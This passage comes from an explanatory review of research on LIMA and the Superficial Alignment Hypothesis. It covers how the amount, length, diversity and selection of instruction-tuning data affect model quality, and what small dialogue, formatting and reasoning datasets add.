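Here *w* is the win rate in percent, *N* is the number of examples, and *C* sets the starting level. The scaling coefficient α measures how quickly the win rate rises as the dataset grows. It was 2.86 for LIMA's data, 4.43 for Open Assistant and 6.95 for Humpback. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds α × 0.69 percentage points, or about 2 points for LIMA's data and nearly 5 for Humpback's.

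A dataset with a low coefficient can still be good, since a model can start from a high level and improve slowly. LIMA's coefficient is also hard to compare with the others because its curve presumably covers only growth up to the dataset's 1,000 examples, whereas Humpback's extends to tens of thousands. LIMA's coefficient therefore doesn't contradict the flat curve in its ablation, which began at 2,000 examples.

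The larger models differed more clearly. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, LIMA 65B won 62.7% of the time and Humpback 65B won 83.7%. Human judges also preferred Humpback to LIMA. Humpback had trained on about 45,000 examples, including 3,200 that people had written specifically as answers to prompts.

Humpback's results are easier to reconcile with LIMA's than Li and colleagues imply. They contrast their results with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which they take to mean that a few thousand good examples are sufficient. But Humpback's web passages added kinds of task that were rare or absent in the original 3,200 examples, so diversity grew along with size, and the rating step kept quality up. LIMA's ablation increased only size. Humpback's results are roughly what one would expect if Zhou and colleagues were right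 to suggest that improvement depends on "prompt diversity while maintaining high quality responses". They do count against the stronger idea that there is little left to gain after the first thousand examples.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the responses were evaluated. A judge comparing two responses side by side can notice small improvements that don't show up in an average grade on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues used side-by-side comparisons to test LIMA itself but not in the ablations, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

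The AlpacaEval results also include a case that supports LIMA's argument. Guanaco 33B, trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 66.0% of its comparisons, while a 33-billion-parameter model that another group trained on 161,000 examples from the same project won 55.0%. Different training methods may explain part of the gap, but the extra data evidently did not guarantee a better model.

### Picking the longest responses

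Choosing and writing LIMA's examples took a great deal of work. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2024) tried a much easier method, keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a later Meta model, separately on the longest Alpaca examples and on LIMA's examples. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses on five sets of test prompts, including LIMA's own. The model trained on the Alpaca examples won 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. The result was almost the same when Google's PaLM-2 was the judge.

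The judges may simply have preferred long responses. Zhao and colleagues answer that LIMA's training responses were twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones (531 tokens against 257), and that the two models wrote responses of similar length when tested (212 against 225). This is a good argument that length does not fully explain the win over LIMA. They also forced models trained on other Alpaca selections to write longer responses, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. However, neither that test nor their human study included LIMA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, the Alpaca-trained model's responses were about a third longer than the LIMA-trained model's.

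The result also depends on the base model. The longest Alpaca examples won again with Mistral-7B, by 44.2% to 33.9%, but LIMA's examples won with Llama-2-13B, by 44.3% to 36.2%. Even with Llama-2-7B, LIMA's data did better on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 55.9% against 54.1% for the longest Alpaca examples and 53.1% for the base model.

So 1,000 examples chosen without careful curation by hand can work about as well as LIMA's when a model judges the results. This doesn't show that the human effort was wasted, and sorting by length still relies on such effort, because the Alpaca responses came from text-davinci-003 and human feedback had already shaped them. Zhao and colleagues got much better results when GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 long responses to improve their style and detail. The model trained on the rewritten set beat the LIMA-trained one in about 60% of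 comparisons and lost about 20%, averaged over the three base models.

Their experiment also supports "less is more" better than LIMA's own comparison with Alpaca does, because the small dataset is a subset of the large one. With Llama-2-7B, the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples beat the model trained on all 52,000 in 72.4% of comparisons and lost 15.2%. In the human study, where participants were told to ignore length, the model trained on the smaller dataset won 71.0% of 425 judgements. Most of Alpaca's responses are very short (the average is about 50 tokens), and training on all of them seems to have taught the model to write short answers that people liked less.

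### Choosing data by difficulty, coverage or similarity

Researchers have since tried many automatic ways to choose training examples, but random choice has been hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five measures of how difficult an example is for the model, on the theory that harder examples teach more. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, randomly chosen examples worked at least as well as the difficult ones.

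Pandia and colleagues explain these results by coverage, meaning how well the chosen examples represent the whole dataset. They grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's distribution across the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Difficult examples tended to come from a few clusters, while random samples matched the full dataset closely. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether poor coverage causes the lower accuracy, but their experiment is a better test of diversity than comparing Stack Exchange with wikiHow because every selection comes from the same source.

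*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a similar benefit from an algorithm that can trade diversity against quality. More diversity improved average and worst-case responses but had little effect on the best ones. Selecting for diversity also meant accepting some lower-rated examples.

Training examples can also be selected for their similarity to the intended task. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected examples from a pool of 5.8 million and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. Most selection methods did worse than a random sample balanced across sources. The best method compared the model's internal representation of each candidate with its representation of a few sample questions from the target tasks. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction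 Selection*, found that no method of this kind was best in every case, and that the advantage of good selection shrank as more examples were selected.

Quality remains the vaguest of the three notions. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well on hard benchmarks as one trained on correct solutions, or slightly better. They suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems. The quality of the model that wrote the solutions mattered more clearly. When an 8-billion-parameter model had written them, going from 400 examples to 1,600 (with 16 passes through each) raised the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. When a much weaker model had written them, a larger training budget lowered the best result from 54.0% to 49.5%. These results resemble the Humpback finding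 that more data helps only if the data is good, but they also show that a correct final answer is a poor definition of "good".

### How many examples are enough?

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) made the largest controlled comparison in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*. They fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets, and tested them mainly on benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 from the same dataset, and found that using more examples did not consistently improve accuracy.

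This agrees with LIMA about quantity, but in the same experiments, 1,000 of LIMA's curated examples gave no substantial advantage over random samples of 1,000 from Alpaca or UltraChat, another large set of conversations. The best predictor of improvement was the base model's perplexity on the training text, with lower perplexity predicting greater improvement. Average length was only weakly related to improvement.

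An average over many benchmarks can hide large differences between skills. Pandia and colleagues found this when they trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of a 50,000-example sample from Tülu 3, a mixture that covers many domains. The table shows their results when they selected examples for coverage. MMLU tests academic knowledge, BBH tests reasoning, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write working Python code.

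| Examples | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| 2,500 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| 5,000 | 62.7 | 49.6 | 34.9 |
| 12,500 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| 50,000 (all) | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Training on 500 examples gave about the same scores on the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as training on 50,000. The score on the code benchmark rose by half as examples were added and was still rising at the largest training set. Whether a small training set appears to be enough therefore depends on which benchmarks a study uses.

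Results for mathematics are mixed. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, found that a well-chosen tenth of two popular datasets beat the full data on most benchmarks, but the full version of one dataset, WizardLM, was better by about 3 points on school mathematics problems. In *InstructDiff* (2026), training on a random 10,000 of 100,000 mathematics examples gave a slightly higher score than training on the whole set (27.9 against 27.2), and training on a selected 10,000 gave 29.8.

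*LIMI* (2025) extends LIMA's "less is more" slogan to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. It reports that a model trained on 128 times fewer examples scored about 40% higher than one trained on 10,000 coding examples. As with LIMA and Alpaca, the small and large datasets came from different sources, so the comparison shows that the small one was better, but not that its size helped.

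The number of skills a model needs probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. When Ivison and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their seven benchmarks, with 10,000 well-chosen examples per model, the average score was 50.5. A single model for all seven reached 50.9 with 326,000 examples. That was about as good as training on the entire pool of 5.8 million, and selecting more than a million did better than using everything. Most of the pool was therefore unnecessary, but the useful part was still hundreds of times larger than LIMA's dataset. Developers of general-purpose assistants still use datasets on that scale. The supervised stage of Tülu 3 has 939,000 examples, and Kopiczko and colleagues describe millions as normal for current models.

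## What a few examples add, and whether the hypothesis follows

Two small experiments in the LIMA paper show that a handful of training examples can improve a model considerably when they fill a specific gap, although an all-round assistant may need hundreds of thousands.

### Thirty dialogues

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples is a single prompt with a single response, so fine-tuning included no multi-turn conversations. Zhou and colleagues tested the model in ten live conversations and graded every response as excellent, a pass or a fail. LIMA could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to do what the user wanted within three exchanges.

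They then gathered 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains. They trained a new version of LIMA from the original LLaMA on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts.

| | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Responses graded | 42 | 46 |
| Excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Pass | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Fail | 35.7% (15) | 2.2% (1) |

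Taking each conversation as a whole, the new version was significantly better in seven and tied in three.

In one published pair of conversations, the user asks the model to imagine being a scientist with a new time machine and say where it would travel first. The original LIMA picks the Apollo 11 landing. When asked to turn this into a fictional essay, it repeats its answer almost word for word and adds a paragraph about the machine's limits. A later rewrite opens with the same text. The version trained on dialogues picks ancient Egypt, writes a story about meeting the royal adviser Imhotep, and explains its odd choice of title when the user questions it.

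Ten conversations is a small sample, and the responses within each one are not independent, because a model that has lost track of the conversation tends to fail again. Counting whole conversations is therefore safer than counting responses. If the two versions were equally good, a split as lopsided as seven to nil would occur about 1.6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Bias is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues do not report who graded the conversations or whether the graders knew which version they were reading. The person typing the user's side could also press one version harder than the other, and the follow-up questions in the published pair of conversations soon diverge. A drop from 15 failures to one is probably too big for generous grading to explain, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

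Zhou and colleagues see the result as a sign that the ability to converse comes from pretraining and that the 30 dialogues only brought it out. That is plausible, since web text contains many conversations. But they did not test LLaMA on the same conversations, with a sample dialogue in the prompt, so we can't tell how well it could already converse. Training on 1,000 single exchanges may have made LIMA worse at conversation than LLaMA, in which case the dialogues partly reversed that loss.

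### Six examples of structured answers

LIMA's 1,000 examples include six that the authors added because, in preliminary experiments, the model could not reliably follow instructions about the structure of an answer. These examples set formatting requirements, such as a product page with sections called Highlights, About the Product and How to Use, or a list of questions and answers based on an article.

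Zhou et al. compared LIMA with a version trained on only the other 994 examples. One prompt asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, including goals, a timeline and a budget. The 994-example version wrote an executive summary for an invented Java Jolt Coffee Bar in Pittsburgh and listed what the plan would include, but did not write the plan itself. LIMA wrote all five parts under the requested headings, with details such as $50 a month for an email service, although its training data contains no marketing plans. Another prompt asked for a news story in bullet points. LIMA produced the bullets, while the 994-example version continued in newspaper prose, much as a base model would.

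These are two selected examples, and Zhou and colleagues report no grades or counts for this test. They fit the hypothesis well, since six training examples are very unlikely to have taught the model what goes into a marketing plan. But they also show that 994 good training examples had not taught it to follow formatting instructions in general. Zhou and colleagues noticed the gap by reading responses to their development prompts and then wrote examples to fill it, so a small dataset may depend on someone knowing what is missing from it.

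### The argument from the results to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues write that LIMA's success "strongly supports" the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. LIMA answers a wide range of prompts well after training on 1,000 examples.
2. So few examples cannot have taught it the knowledge and skills that it shows.
3. That knowledge and those skills therefore come from pretraining.
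4. What holds for these prompts holds for alignment in general, so large-scale instruction tuning and RLHF matter less than people had assumed.

LIMA answers well as measured by people's preferences, but those preferences don't show whether its answers are true. In the time-machine conversation, for example, LIMA's response describes Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

LIMA's knowledge almost certainly comes from pretraining, because 1,000 examples contain too few facts to account for what it can discuss. The source of its skills is less clear, because fine-tuning might teach a general procedure, such as working out what a user is asking for, that applies to every topic.

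### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested that possibility by removing the prompts, the part of the data that could teach such a procedure. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on LIMA's responses with every prompt replaced by an empty string.

A model judge then compared each model's responses with those of the same base model trained on both LIMA's prompts and its responses, adjusting for length. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on datasets that each contain only one kind of task. In the table, 50% would mean a model was as good as the one trained on LIMA's full data.

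| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on the responses alone worked almost as well as training on the full data. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the prompt, which might have revealed those prompts to the model. When they removed the restatements, OLMo's win rate hardly changed.

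To test whether the base models could already match responses to prompts, they also measured how often a model gave a prompt's own response a higher probability than a response to some other prompt, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before any fine-tuning and 77.4% after training on LIMA. OLMo scored about 74% both times. Fine-tuning on LIMA did not improve this ability. Apparently, the base models can already match answers to requests but give almost any sort of helpful answer too low a probability to produce it.

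The results from narrow datasets are even more surprising, because a model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. Models trained on mathematics problems also answered other kinds of question, though they often ended with the four hash signs and a number that close each solution in their training data. The models trained on chess were the exception and produced almost nothing but chess games.

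Hewitt and colleagues reached a 24.4% win rate with Llama-2-7B without any further training. They adjusted the model's probabilities with three hand-written rules: one made it more likely to stop as the response grew longer, one changed the probabilities of 15 words, and one penalised repetition. Dropping any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

This is better evidence for the role of pretraining than anything in the LIMA paper, because a book of poems cannot teach a model to answer questions about geography. But every model trained on a narrow dataset lost to the LIMA-trained one at least two-thirds of the time, so LIMA's curated examples do more than get a model to answer questions.

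Developers increasingly mix instructions and responses into their pretraining data. If Llama 2's developers did so, its base model had already received some of the training that the hypothesis treats as a separate stage. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include such data, and its results were similar to Llama 2's.

### RLHF and the limits of the evidence

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from LIMA's prompts to alignment as a whole. The paper reports no experiment applying RLHF to LLaMA 65B, so it provides no direct evidence of what RLHF would have added.

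Even if pretraining supplies every capability, a model might still need RLHF to use them reliably. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning matters less than whether training makes existing behaviour more likely or adds new behaviour. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, so its RLHF stage may have been "superficial" in LIMA's sense, but contractors still clearly preferred the result.

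The claim about large-scale instruction tuning is easier to test. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) looked at tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and, separately, on 1,000 examples each of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. GPT-4o then compared the responses using the same instructions as LIMA's judges.

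| Test | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved less than a third as many problems as the other model. On the multihop questions, it preferred the more accurate model, so preferences sometimes match accuracy, but that test had only 100 questions. The mathematics result is a reason for caution about LIMA's own evaluation, which used preferences and helpfulness grades and included no test with right and wrong answers.

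Raghavendra and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of task data. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* depends on the model and the task. They then had GPT-4o sort the mistakes on mathematics and multihop questions by type. Formatting errors dropped within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling as the models trained on more data. LIMA's authors were apparently right about style, and style needed even fewer examples than they used.

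Another of their experiments tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned models on them. Accuracy on multihop questions about the events rose from 12% to 37% for the base model, and from 27% to 55% for a model already trained on multihop reasoning. Fine-tuning can evidently teach some new facts, though 100 events are a tiny fraction of what a model learns in pretraining.

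In LIMA's defence, Raghavendra and colleagues set out to refute a stronger claim than the paper makes. In their version of the hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, and a few examples can "saturate" its performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and claimed only that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model. The jump to 46.5% on GSM8K is also compatible with the hypothesis, since it took only 1,000 examples and Llama-3 may already have had most of the ability.

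This defence works for the hypothesis but not for the conclusion about large-scale tuning. If reasoning keeps improving as thousands of examples are added, a developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics has good reason to collect that many, wherever the underlying ability comes from.

Token-by-token comparisons also suggest that reasoning differs from instruction-following. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took responses from a model trained to reason at length and checked how often smaller models would have chosen a different next token. For non-reasoning models, the rate of disagreement fell as the response went on, then rose again and settled at around 30%. Between an instruction-tuned model and a base model, it fell and stayed low. They conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following". Yet most of the disputed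 tokens were words like "wait" and "perhaps", which look like style. Writing "wait" can prompt a model to check its work, however, so the distinction between style and ability may not hold here.

### Measuring how little is needed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put a number in place of the vague "sufficiently". Their definition of complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, comes in two forms. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a program *P*, the complexity without a pretrained model is

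$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

and the complexity when the program can use a model with parameters θ is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks the first number is large and the second is small. Including the target score answers the objection about saturation, because a task can require little to do well and a great deal to do perfectly.

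Neither quantity is computable, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds on the second quantity. The programs contained compressed training examples, a small set of extra parameters, or a prompt. The researchers included the code in each program's length but excluded standard software libraries.

With minimal prompting, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. A low score, such as the 14.7% for Llama-3 trained on LIMA's data, therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability to solve the problems.

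They also compared models before and after post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining. Post-training mainly shortened the program needed for good performance. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on a test of instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference.

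Post-training also raised the best achievable scores, which is harder to describe as bringing out abilities the model already had. The best GSM8K result for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Before post-training, reaching even the lower figure took a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the post-training data included the training sets for both tests, which could explain part of the change.

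Their framework does not define how short a program must be to count as superficial, and they cannot estimate how long one would have to be without the model. They also measure only the finished program, not the search that found it.

### Small datasets for reasoning and agents

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) extended the small-data approach to competition mathematics. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 worked solutions raised its accuracy on a 2024 American competition exam from 16.5% to 63.3%. In the agent study *LIMI*, training on 78 records of people and GPT-5 completing tasks together raised GLM-4.5's score on a benchmark of agent tasks from 45.1% to 73.5%.

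Both projects started with models that had already been post-trained. They show that a few examples can greatly improve a finished assistant, whereas LIMA's claim is about base models. LIMO's solutions also came from reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so LIMO still relied partly on the large-scale training of another model.
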